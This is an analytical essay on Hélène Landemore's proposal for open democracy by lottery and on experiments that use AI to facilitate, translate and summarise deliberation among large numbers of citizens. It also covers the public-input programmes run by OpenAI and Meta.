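# Hélène Landemore on AI, mass deliberation and open democracy

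## What is open democracy, and why is deliberation hard to extend to millions?

Hélène Landemore is a French political theorist at Yale University. Her best-known proposal is open democracy, a model in which ordinary citizens, rather than elected politicians, set the political agenda and make the laws. Most of these citizens would be chosen by lottery, a method political theorists call sortition. Organisers use sortition to choose the members of a citizens' assembly, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members hear evidence, deliberate, and then make a recommendation or decision. "Mini-public" is the broader term for any small deliberating group that mirrors a larger population.

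Landemore developed the proposal over three books. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that many people who think differently can reach better decisions than a few clever ones. *Open Democracy* (2020) contains the institutional design. In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), written for general readers, she concludes that electoral democracy can no longer be saved. In 2023, Landemore advised OpenAI on its programme for gathering public input on AI.

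### What is wrong with elections

Landemore first tried the usual repairs, such as campaign-finance rules and better civic education. She now thinks the fault lies in elections themselves.

Landemore's argument is partly historical. In *No Time for Castles*, a 2021 interview in Green European Journal, she points out that the founders of representative government wanted an alternative to democracy as much as to monarchy. People began calling such regimes democracies only around 1830 in the United States and France, and around 1870 in Britain. Later reformers gave the vote to workers, women and black citizens, which in her view extended the right to choose rulers rather than the power to rule.

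Landemore (2017), in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, tests representative government against five criteria that the political scientist Robert Dahl set for any democratic association. All adults must be included, their votes must count equally, and they must be able to participate effectively, understand the issues and control the agenda. She thinks representative government meets the first two criteria where every adult has an equal vote, but fails the other three. Voting every few years connects citizens only loosely to any particular decision, and someone who wants a neglected issue on the agenda can do little except press from outside. As for understanding, she thinks the founders meant elections and independent representatives to make up for voters' presumed ignorance.

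Her third complaint is that voters favour charisma, social standing and even height, so shy or ordinary people rarely reach office. Cleaning up campaign money, she argues, would not change that. The journalist Osita Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, a hostile review of her latest book, replies that the United States has more than 500,000 elected officials, most of them obscure, and that a seat on a local sanitation board hardly requires charisma. That is a fair point about local office but a weaker defence of national legislatures, where Landemore can also cite research showing that policy follows the preferences of the rich, even in Germany, Denmark and Norway. This research is evidence against elections as they now work, though it can't show that a lottery would do better.

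### Five principles and a lottery

Open democracy rests on five principles. The first is participation rights. Citizens can vote, and those who collect enough signatures can also put a proposal on the agenda (a citizens' initiative) or force a referendum on a law they dislike (a right of referral). The second is deliberation, an exchange of reasons among equals before anyone decides. The third is majority rule, which settles any disagreement that remains after deliberation. The fourth is democratic representation, and the fifth is transparency, so that people can see what others do in their name. Landemore's 2017 list was slightly different and included rotation in office as a separate principle.

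In *Open Democracy*, a speech to a Council of Europe conference shortly before her book of that name appeared, Landemore singled out representation as the principle that requires a shift in thinking. She wants people to stop equating it with election. In her view, citizens chosen by lottery can represent others. So can the people who turn up to a town-hall meeting, although self-selection usually yields an unrepresentative group. She also allows for "liquid" representation, in which people may give their vote to anyone they trust, and that person may pass it on. But she favors the lottery most, because it gives everyone the same chance of being chosen and brings in the widest range of experience a small group can hold.

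Landemore calls the central institution of open democracy an open mini-public. In a symposium on her 2020 book, the philosopher Joshua Cohen describes it as a randomly selected body with a general remit. The wider public can reach it through initiatives, referrals and a permanent online platform, and central issues ultimately go to a referendum. Daniela Cammack, a scholar of Greek democracy, says it is meant to have between 150 and about a thousand members.

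Cohen asks whether open democracy is an alternative to elections or a supplement. Landemore replies that it is an alternative in theory, but that in practice most Western countries will get a hybrid. She could accept an elected executive if it were clearly subordinate to the legislature. She warns against adding lottery-based bodies without taking power from elected ones, because this invites rival claims to legitimacy and then paralysis. Her position has since hardened. In the 2020 speech she asked for citizens' assemblies at least on a par with elected chambers, but in the 2026 book, as Nwanevu quotes it, her favoured system "does away with politicians entirely".

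A practical weakness of sortition is that most people who are drawn decline to serve. The political scientist Christopher Achen, in Mansbridge's symposium, notes that about 80 percent declined in Iceland, and well over 90 percent in Canada and the Netherlands. Well-educated people held more than double their proportionate share of seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Landemore replies that organisers now use quotas, fees and paid child care to correct the sample, and that elected chambers are far more skewed. The comparison with elected chambers probably favours her on wealth and education. But quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure, and they don't usually measure willingness to give up many weekends to politics. Compulsory service, like jury duty, would deal with that, and Landemore mentions it as a possibility without committing herself to it.

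### Do more heads decide better?

Landemore defends a lottery as fair, but she also makes an epistemic claim, that inclusive groups tend to get things right. She argues that a group's ability to solve problems depends heavily on its cognitive diversity, meaning the variety of ways its members see and approach a problem, and that making each member more competent is no substitute for this diversity.

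This draws on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, usually summarized as "diversity trumps ability". The theorem assumes that every possible solution to a problem has a value, and that everyone agrees on those values. Each person searches using their own method and stops when it finds nothing better. People with the same training tend to stop in the same places. In a mixed group, when one member is stuck, another's method may find an improvement, so the group stops only at a solution that no member can improve. Under certain conditions (among them a hard problem and a large, varied pool of reasonably able people), a random draw from the pool will beat a team of the best individual performers. Landemore gives the example of a code that a mathematician, a poet and a linguist might crack sooner than three top mathematicians.

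Cohen objects to the assumption that "everyone agrees on the values". The theorem requires a shared objective, but much of politics is disagreement about objectives. Nwanevu makes the same point by distinguishing the task of jurors deciding whether a man committed a murder from that of citizens deciding whether to have a death penalty.

In *Democratic Reason*, Landemore replies that much apparent conflict over values is conflict over facts. Democrats and Republicans who quarrel about the size of government may share basic norms but disagree about what government programmes do. She concedes that this has limits, and names Lebanon as a country perhaps too divided for the benefits to appear. In *Open Democracy* she adds that deliberation can itself create common ground, citing the Icelandic assembly that converted from paganism to Christianity in the summer of 999 after some impressive speeches.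 Cohen is wary of generalising from that example. He finds more promise in her comparison of Switzerland with Belgium, which suggests that democratic conditions make deep disagreement easier to manage. Nwanevu argues that the causation often runs the other way, and that people disagree about how the world works because they already disagree about how it should work.

The theorem therefore supports her argument best when the goal is already set and the question is how to reach it. It helps much less on a question like assisted dying, where the case for an assembly has to rest on fair representation and the quality of the discussion. France has held assemblies on both kinds of question.

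### Two French conventions

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax and the national consultation that followed them. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions in a spirit of social justice. They worked for about nine months and produced 149 proposals, some on matters as technical as building codes. Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "with no filter" to regulators, parliament or a referendum. Some members of parliament called the convention anti-democratic because nobody had elected it.

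The government filtered the proposals after all, leaving out compulsory deep renovation of buildings by 2040, for example. Accounts of how many proposals succeeded differ widely. According to *Policy by the People*, a review of the political scientist Ethan Porter's 2026 book, Porter says that almost all the recommendations became law. Landemore, in the symposium, puts the share at no less than 25 percent and calls the resulting climate bill the most ambitious France had seen, but she also writes there that parliament implemented few of the proposals. She has good reason to count generously, so her lower figure is safer. Porter also reports that the members ended up very dissatisfied and felt that politicians had taken control away from them, which is hard to reconcile with almost all their recommendations becoming law.

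Landemore judges the proposals comparable in quality to what a parliament might have produced. That is a respectable result for 150 amateurs, but a slightly awkward one for her view that elections select the wrong people.

The second convention, on the end of life, met in 2022 and 2023 with about 185 members. Landemore had been an observer at the climate convention, but this time she served on the governance committee, as Claudia Chwalisz notes in *Politics Without Politicians*, an interview about the book. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies and counts Landemore among its founding advisers. The convention's members had to deal with medical evidence and with moral questions that have no agreed answer. Porter, who is not won over by Landemore's argument, finds her account of how they learned from experts and argued respectfully across their differences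 "nothing less than inspiring". At the end they handed over a thick set of policy proposals, which elected officials were free to act on or ignore.

So neither convention had the final say. Before any country adopts the whole scheme, Porter would like to see one clearly successful assembly have the final say on a pressing national issue. Cohen adds that every modern example has operated with the authorisation of elected institutions, and might have gone differently without them. Landemore answers that parties and parliaments were obstacles as much as preconditions in France and Iceland, which may be true even if Cohen is right.

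Porter also doubts that a lottery can do away with politicians. He points to a member of the climate convention whom Landemore calls Omar, a paediatric surgeon and the son of immigrants, who shouted at experts to stop treating the members like children. Landemore found Omar unpleasant and was puzzled that the group liked and respected him. Porter sees him as a budding political leader, and expects that in a permanent assembly the shy and the tired would gradually defer to people like Omar, and might one day want to vote for them.

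### Citizens outside the assembly

Nwanevu mainly objects that Landemore's scheme would disempower the public as well as the politicians. Citizens would lose the right to vote for a representative and the right to stand for office, and would get "one person, one lottery ticket" in exchange. He observes that a losing ticket is just a piece of paper. The odds support his point. With roughly 270 million American adults and a national assembly of a thousand, the chance of being picked in any one draw is 1 in 270,000. Even with a fresh assembly every year for sixty years, the chance over a lifetime would be about 1 in 4,500. Landemore says people would have better luck with state and local assemblies, but Nwanevu replies that a say on a bike lane does not make up for having none on war or health care.

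He also doesn't accept that the people inside an assembly can stand in for those outside. Two people of the same age, class and race may argue differently, and one draw may include a more eloquent advocate than another. Two assemblies could then reach opposite conclusions on the same question, and it would be unclear which one spoke for the public.

Her best answer is that citizens would also have powers that don't depend on the lottery. In the 2017 essay, Landemore says that someone who never gets a seat could still launch an initiative, contribute to the assembly's work through an online platform, and vote in a referendum whose options citizens have helped to shape. She is firmer in Mansbridge's symposium, where the political theorist Peter Stone accused her of leaving the people as a body even less to do than James Madison did. She replied that open democracy cannot be legitimate unless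 the whole people authorises it from time to time by referendum. She thinks citizens should be able to trigger these referendums themselves and mostly decide how often to hold them.

If those referendums are binding, people outside the assembly keep some formal power, because they can help strike down a law. But Nwanevu finds the 2026 book ambiguous about the referendums' authority. Even binding referendums would not replace the power to dismiss the people who govern. Cammack adds that anyone who wishes can take part in an election, so those who stay at home can be presumed content to let others decide. Nobody can presume that about people who wanted a seat in the assembly and did not get one.

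### The problem of scale

Referendums give everyone a vote but do not include everyone in the deliberation, which matters a great deal by Landemore's own standard as a deliberative democrat. Deliberative democrats hold that a law is legitimate, meaning it has the moral authority to command obedience, only if it results from public and inclusive deliberation among free and equal people. They think adding up votes is not enough, because those who must obey a law are owed reasons they could weigh and dispute.

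In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore estimates that real deliberation is limited to somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. If each of France's 67 million inhabitants spoke for one minute, hearing them all would take about 127 years without a break. A large country therefore has to leave deliberation to a small group, and most citizens have no part in the process that was supposed to make the laws legitimate. Choosing the group at random instead of electing it makes it more representative but not much larger.

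Early deliberative theory did not address this problem. Cohen's 1989 model is an association of equal citizens who justify the terms of their common life to one another through public argument, something like a seminar or a jury extended to a whole society. He did not mention representatives. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought the model both impractical and undesirable. He argued that democratic procedure must operate within a social life that it does not regulate. Landemore reads him as partly concerned that people should remain free to associate and talk without political direction.

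Habermas accordingly divided the public sphere into two tracks. The formal track consists of parliament, courts and administrative agencies, where participants test proposals by argument and make decisions. The informal track is everything else, including newspapers, associations and conversations in cafés, where people discover problems and put them on the agenda. Parties, the media and organised opinion stand between the two. Habermas compared them to sluices, the gates that control water in a canal, because they let some concerns through to lawmakers and hold others back.

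Landemore admires the model but rejects it. She mainly questions why anyone should trust unregulated talk to produce a fair agenda. Habermas conceded that inequality and distorted communication do more damage in the informal sphere than in parliaments, but he thought the freedom of the informal sphere justified this. She finds little in his work to support that judgement. Some people are never heard. Officials influence the public more than the public influences them, because a handful of officials can coordinate and a scattered public can't. Conversations that nobody intends as agenda-setting may also not produce an agenda. She blames the resulting gap between what people want and what governments do for the Trump vote, Brexit and the Yellow Vests. This explanation is plausible, but she offers no test of it.

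Cohen defends the informal track in Mansbridge's symposium. He recalls that during the Vietnam War people kept asking protesters for their plan to end it, and says the right answer was that they didn't need a plan to know something was wrong. That kind of moral exploration may suffer if all public talk is drawn into practical lawmaking. Landemore responds, in the Green European Journal interview, by pointing to the harm done under the present arrangement. Movements such as Black Lives Matter do shift the agenda, but many Yellow Vests were seriously injured before the government listened. She would rather build institutions that such movements can enter without using force.

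Other theorists have treated the problem of scale as a choice between good deliberation and mass participation. James Fishkin, a political scientist known for running deliberative polls with random samples of citizens, accepts that mass participation has to give way because good deliberation needs small groups. The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects this trade-off. She sees a few hundred well-informed people deciding for everyone else as another form of elitism, and holds that there can be "no democratization without mass participation". Landemore also quotes this line as "no democratization without improved mass deliberation". That version is much harder to meet, since a referendum with high turnout would meet only the first.

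Landemore agrees with Lafont's goal but thinks Lafont offers no good way to reach it. Lafont's model of deliberation open to the masses is the United States Supreme Court, where ordinary citizens can bring their grievances but a few appointed judges do the deliberating. Simone Chambers, another theorist who regrets the turn to small groups, hopes for a better kind of political rhetoric, but Landemore finds no explanation of how to produce it. Landemore herself gives up the idea of including everyone in one conversation. She returns to Cohen's ideal and looks for ways to approximate it through organised deliberation among far more people than any parliament or single assembly can hold. These people would set the agenda, and a smaller body would make the decisions.

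## How could AI bring deliberation to millions of people?

Landemore begins with France's Great National Debate, in which the government tried to involve the whole country and used hardly any AI. President Macron decided to hold the debate in December 2018, during the Yellow Vest protests, and it covered taxation, public services, the environment and democracy. Over two months in 2019, people held about 10,000 town-hall meetings, filled nearly 19,000 grievance books and posted comments on a government website. Organisers also selected people by lot for regional assemblies of about 100 members each.

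Landemore cautiously estimates that 1.5 percent of the population, or roughly a million people, took part. She counts about 500,000 people at local meetings and between 500,000 and 1.5 million online, so the total could be as high as 2 million, or 3 percent, if nobody did both. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), she puts it at 1.5 million. She also says that the website gathered 1.9 million contributions and later that companies analysed 6 million, without explaining the difference. She gives the number of regional assemblies as both 21 and 18, but 21 is probably right, because she breaks it down into 13 in mainland regions, seven overseas and one for young people.

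Most of this was not deliberation. People could post on the website but could not reply to one another. Volunteers chaired the local meetings without trained facilitators, and Landemore saw the usual hierarchies of age, sex and race take over. Retired people, men and Macron supporters were overrepresented, while the working-class people from the edges of towns who had started the protests mostly stayed away. Nobody had a good way to combine the grievance books, web comments and conclusions of the randomly selected assemblies.

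Even so, she sees the debate as a rough "third track" between the two that Habermas described. It gave ordinary citizens an organised place to shape an agenda that parliament and government could then act on. It also prompted discussion elsewhere, including a rival "True Debate" run by critics of the official one, which drew about 45,000 participants. She asks how a country could repeat this with more people, a fairer cross-section of the public and a real exchange of reasons.

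### Why not just collect opinions?

AI could read and summarise what millions of people write, but Landemore rejects this as a substitute for deliberation. The researcher Martin Hilbert proposed a version of it in 2009, in which citizens would write out their political views and an AI would turn them into a programme for politicians to carry out. Landemore thinks this would give a much richer picture than a poll, but citizens wouldn't have to give each other reasons or listen to them.

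Polis is harder to classify as deliberation. Taiwan's government has used this online platform on questions such as how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. People write short statements and vote on other people's. An algorithm groups those who vote alike and shows which statements win support across the groups. Landemore says that Taiwan has used it to consult 12 million people, nearly half the population, and that in a newer version people can question a language model that represents each group. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that Polis disables direct replies to discourage quarrels. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* adds that a format built on separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind them. Polis is excellent at finding agreement that already exists, but by Landemore's own definition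 only a small part of it is deliberation.

### One room for everybody

The retired Russian engineer Cyril Velikanov and his co-author Alexander Prossove propose a more ambitious design called Mass Online Deliberation. They want thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people in a single online space, where each person addresses the whole community. Citizens' assemblies, by contrast, usually split people into small groups and combine the results afterwards.

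In rough outline, the process would begin with someone posting a proposal or commenting on one. An algorithm passes the contribution to a few randomly chosen participants, who moderate it and judge its quality. The algorithm also clusters similar proposals and arguments into a map of the whole discussion that anyone can explore. People respond to what they find there, and the community moves from proposing ideas to arguing about them, evaluating them and finally deciding. If the participants speak several languages, the algorithm finds volunteers to translate. Landemore would have AI do the moderating, clustering, editing and translating itself, so that people only have to judge the proposals. She hopes this would attract more participants.

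Landemore has several doubts. So far only the evaluation step has been tried, in a Finnish project on off-road traffic law that she worked on. Nobody knows whether the map would still be usable with millions of contributors. In so large a crowd, people can easily scroll, tweak a sentence and leave the arguing to others, and those with unpopular views may not feel safe enough to defend them.

The participants would also be volunteers. Velikanov isn't very worried about this, because James Fishkin and Robert Luskin found only small differences between people who accepted an invitation to a deliberative poll and people who declined. Landemore answers that Fishkin and Luskin's invitations went to a random sample and came with unusual incentives, while open online projects tend to attract a very skewed crowd. She grants that a skewed crowd can do good work, as Wikipedia's editors do. Better software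 might solve some of the other problems, but it can't do much to change who chooses to take part.

### Thousands of assemblies

Landemore therefore turns to a design that starts with a lottery. She calls the design Many Rotating Mini-publics in the version of *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?* published in 2024. She begins with a thought experiment in which all 67 million people in France split into 670,000 assemblies of 100. Members of each assembly talk in small groups, switching groups until they have all met. Organisers then reshuffle everyone into new assemblies, and the process repeats until everyone in France has talked to everyone else.

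Landemore knows that this would take too long, though she doesn't calculate how long. Each person in France would have to meet 66,999,999 others and could meet at most 99 new people per round, so the process would need at least about 677,000 rounds. If each round lasted a day and a half, like the regional assemblies of 2019, the process would take about 2,800 years.

Landemore estimates how many people would need to take part by comparing deliberation with voting. People generally accept a referendum if at least half the electorate votes. Deliberation demands much more of them, and a lottery keeps the participants representative even when most people aren't included, so she tentatively suggests that 10 to 15 percent of the population might be enough. In France that would be 6.7 to 10 million people, in 67,000 to 100,500 assemblies.

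She admits that the percentage is somewhat arbitrary, and thinks a better rule might be to stop once new rounds produce no new arguments. But that rule could undermine the case for involving millions, since a few dozen assemblies might exhaust the arguments on many subjects. Her main reason for wanting so many people must then be inclusion, yet her threshold still leaves out at least 85 percent. She suggests that legitimacy may depend on everyone being in the pool, but everyone is also in the pool for a single assembly of 150 people. The better defence is that a French citizen's chance of a seat would rise from about 1 in 450,000 to at least 1 in 10, which would make Nwanevu's complaint about worthless lottery tickets much weaker.

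### What would the AI do?

Assemblies on this scale would need a huge staff. At eight people to a table, 6.7 million participants would fill about 840,000 tables, and human facilitators are expensive. Landemore lists four jobs that people already do in assemblies and that AI could do more cheaply:

- **Facilitation.** Stanford has a program called Alice that shares out speaking time in groups of seven or eight. Landemore compares it to a smart clock, but expects later versions to keep a conversation going much as a person would.
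- **Translation.** One European deliberative poll needed an army of interpreters for more than 20 languages. She doubts that AI could fully replace the kind of translator who also notices when one group is at a disadvantage and speaks up for it.
- **Fact-checking.** Participants could put factual questions to an assistant during the discussion.
- **Clustering.** Software could sort thousands of contributions into a manageable set of arguments, either during the debate or afterwards.

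Other jobs would be new, because no human could follow thousands of conversations at once. AI could measure how much people are repeating points already made, and tell them when the discussion has stopped making progress. It could score the quality of the discussion as it happens and call in a human supervisor if the score falls. It could show a group a picture of its own opinions, including dissenting ones, which Landemore calls a "cognitive group selfie". It could also carry promising ideas from one assembly to another before they are forgotten.

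Landemore worries that software looking for catchy ideas might spread hostility to immigrants as readily as a good proposal, so she would have an ethics committee check any problematic ideas first and let participants report abuses.

### How well does AI do these jobs?

The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings in a simulated election to pick one. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. The research involved 5,734 people in Britain, and participants preferred the machine's statements to ones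 written by human mediators 56 percent of the time.

That lead is modest, but a person could not do the job for thousands of groups at once. But the members of a group never talk to each other. Landemore had heard about DeepMind's work in 2022 from Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, and classed it with systems that only aggregate opinions. The finished machine is somewhat more deliberative than that because it includes a round of criticism. It is also hard to scale up. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the groups averaged about five people, and fitting a model to each participant becomes impractical as numbers grow.

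More recent trials put AI into live conversations. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had different information, which pointed to a different candidate, so a group could only be sure of the right answer by pooling what its members knew. In some groups a language model summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement, without being given the answer. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6 percent to 56.5 percent. This is encouraging, but with only 46 groups in each condition the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

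Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They had 879 people, again in groups of three, discuss how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants preferred the discussions with AI and said they felt more included, though participation was no more equal. The facilitators also changed the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

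The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast, since the hiring exercise had a correct answer and dividing money between disaster relief and conservation does not. As with the theorem about diversity, the evidence is strongest where people already agree on the goal. The steering also matters more at Landemore's scale than in a single meeting, because thousands of human facilitators have different biases that partly cancel out, while 67,000 assemblies running the same model could all lean the same way.

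AI may be more useful before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew about a policy, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. All 1,173 participants then debated in groups of three. Debates after the chatbot sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than debates after the video, a fairly small effect that came mainly from groups that disagreed. The same model ran the chatbot and scored the debates, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

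A facilitator that speaks less may also help. In live trials reported in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator that had learned when to step in spoke about a quarter less often than one following expert instructions. Participants described it as patient and neutral, and rated their groups as equally productive with either facilitator.

None of these live trials compared AI with a trained human facilitator. A Finnish experiment compared human moderators with much simpler software. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on Stanford's online platform without one. The platform queues speakers, cuts off long speeches and nudges people who haven't spoken. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed the platform, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that opinions shifted by similar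 amounts in all three settings. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. Simple software may therefore be enough for the basic job of sharing out speaking time.

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, including the participants in a large forum for Meta. That is a high number for this field, but it is less than half a percent of the 6.7 million people that Landemore's lower threshold would require in France.

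AI is weaker at summarising. Enríquez and colleagues favour AI-assisted deliberation, but cite research showing that language models underrepresent minority views in their summaries and are sensitive to the order in which they receive contributions. They conclude that the components can work in carefully designed settings, but don't claim that they already work reliably elsewhere. Landemore sits on an oversight committee for a French project working on such biases with scientists from the CNRS, the national research organisation. A colleague on the project, interviewed by Democracy Technologies, gave the example of how best to present a majority opinion alongside a minority one.

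### Would separate assemblies agree?

Rotating assemblies would be much easier to defend if they tended to reach the same conclusions. The French sociologist Dominique Schnapper doubts that they would, arguing that even the same group could reach a different conclusion if a different person spoke first.

Landemore cites three pieces of evidence on the other side. Two-thirds of Irish voters backed legal abortion in the 2018 referendum, which she calls a striking match with the earlier vote in Ireland's citizens' assembly. In France, pollsters asked the public about 14 major proposals from the climate convention, and all but one had majority support. In the Great National Debate, 12 of 18 regional assemblies independently called for a new democratic body to manage the green transition. One of the organisers told her that this persuaded Macron to set up the climate convention.

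The first two cases compare an assembly with the public, so they don't show that a second assembly would have agreed with the first. And if people in the French poll liked the proposals without having deliberated, it is hard to know what deliberation added.

The regional assemblies are better evidence, since they met at about the same time under similar conditions. But a third of them did not make the recommendation, which was broad. They also weren't fully independent, because each began with an hour-long presentation on the debate so far, though Landemore doubts that this swayed anyone. She accepts that nobody has yet run the test that would settle the matter, which is to hold several assemblies on the same question with members drawn from the same population.

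The Finnish experiment comes closest to testing whether separate assemblies would agree. If random groups in three different settings shift their opinions by similar amounts, the outcome can't depend entirely on who speaks first. But the researchers measured average opinions, while an assembly has to agree on a text, and one persuasive member may have more influence over a text than over an average. AI would also make agreement among assemblies weaker evidence that the public would have agreed too, if software carried ideas between them or the same model facilitated them all.

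### Simulated citizens

If assemblies did converge reliably, the question would be whether AI could replace them by predicting the result. In the introduction to her 2022 draft, Landemore says she will discuss this, and suggests that the benefits might outweigh the worries about legitimacy, "up to a point". She doesn't return to it in the body of the draft. In the abstract of the published chapter, she gives a "qualified yes" to the question of whether AI can help, but doesn't mention simulation.

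*Habermolt* (2026) goes further, exploring "delegating deliberation to AI representatives". It starts from the real difficulty that although AI mediators can now handle thousands of opinions, people still have to find the time to read, write and come back. But simulation is not yet accurate enough to replace people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) identifies a serious fault in a tool meant to reveal what people disagree about. Even a perfect simulation would not meet Landemore's standard, because nobody would have exchanged any reasons, but it might still help organisers decide which questions deserve a real assembly.

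### Should AI be there at all?

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They think parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and that automating those parts would destroy their value. They also think that when citizens' interests conflict, citizens need procedures they can see are fair. But they do see a use for language models in the informal public sphere.

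Landemore could accept much of this for the third track, which only sets the agenda. A program that keeps time or translates does not reason on anyone's behalf. The objection applies more strongly to software that groups similar arguments or selects which ideas to pass on, because it affects what the participants consider. The objection would also become harder to answer if open democracy succeeded, because randomly chosen citizens would then make the laws and the AI that helped them would be part of the formal process.

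The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to the focus on mini-publics. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, they argue that AI engineers and advocates of sortition see politics in a similar way, as the task of combining many points of view to reach a good answer. They would rather study lasting publics, whose members stay organised after the discussion ends.

Rotation partly addresses this, since people in a country where millions regularly deliberate would have more political experience than people in one that occasionally convenes 150. But Landemore's reshuffling would keep breaking up newly formed groups. As the climate convention's members found, an assembly that has disbanded can't come back the next year and punish a government that ignored it, the way a union or protest movement can.

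Governments would also have to be able to use what millions of people told them. Micah Weinberg judges in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation well. Even after five companies had worked through the contributions to the Great National Debate, Landemore found it very hard to draw any conclusions from them.

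## What have AI companies' public-input programmes achieved?

AI companies have run some of the largest experiments in consulting the public about AI. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each run such programmes, and Landemore advised OpenAI on its first. Meta held deliberations, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly collected opinions. All three companies kept the final decisions for themselves.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

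In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), described a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides by a transparent method. But OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now", and said that finding better methods mattered more than the answers themselves. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report within a few months. The suggested questions included when an AI assistant may give medical advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes.

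Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the winners, from the University of Washington, borrowed the idea of case law. Kevin Feng, a team member, explained in OpenAI's recorded talk *Collective Alignment* (2024) that a rule such as "consider both sides" of a political issue gives little guidance when a user asks about four Canadian parties. The team therefore had experts identify the considerations that matter in a given field. Members of the public would then judge possible AI responses to specific cases and rewrite the cases to create new ones. An AI model could later look up these judgements as precedents.

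The Collective Dialogues team used language models to turn what participants said into draft policy clauses. Experts checked the drafts, and participants voted. Every guideline produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But each session included a few people who objected to any limits on which questions an AI could answer, and they strongly disliked what the majority chose.

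In OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a recording of the teams' demonstration day, members of the Generative Social Choice team explained that they wanted a short list of statements that leaves no sizeable group unrepresented. The list fails if such a group dislikes everything on it but could have united behind some other statement. A language model searches for these missing statements and predicts who would agree with them.

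Only some of the projects had people talk to one another. Deliberation at Scale, a mostly Dutch group, matched participants for online conversations, while several other teams mainly gathered votes and judgements. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. That is a reason to prefer deliberation to a quick poll, but it also makes it unclear how long any result stays valid. Some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. The Philippine news organisation Rappler found that speech-recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog and other local languages.

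OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, gave three motives for this work in the 2024 talk. He didn't think any small group could be trusted to choose for humanity. He also thought that models adapted to local values would sell better, and that models behaving as the public wanted would be less likely to provoke severe legislation.

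The team's main published exercise, in August 2025, concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that the people's and the model's rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. This figure may be slightly inflated, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

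Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. The participants never spoke to one another, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, so the exercise fell well short of OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process. But it did lead OpenAI to promise changes to the rules of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The grants had not been designed to produce such changes. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

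### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums come much closer to deliberation in Landemore's sense. After a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, Meta held a forum in December 2022 on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, its name for shared virtual-reality spaces. Meta counts 6,488 participants from 32 countries. They spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals, with arguments for and against each, in small groups on Stanford's automated platform. They also put questions to competing experts. Participants answered the same survey before and after the forum, as did a control group that did not deliberate.

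Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* that support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. Support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated harassment to take a moderation course rose from 67 to 78 percent. Participants were less keen on harsh penalties, and only 43 percent wanted to remove such spaces altogether.

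At the end of the forum, 79 percent of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta says the forum played "a direct role" in one new feature, mute assist, which uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. This is a modest result for so large an exercise, and a slightly odd one, because the forum concentrated on private spaces.

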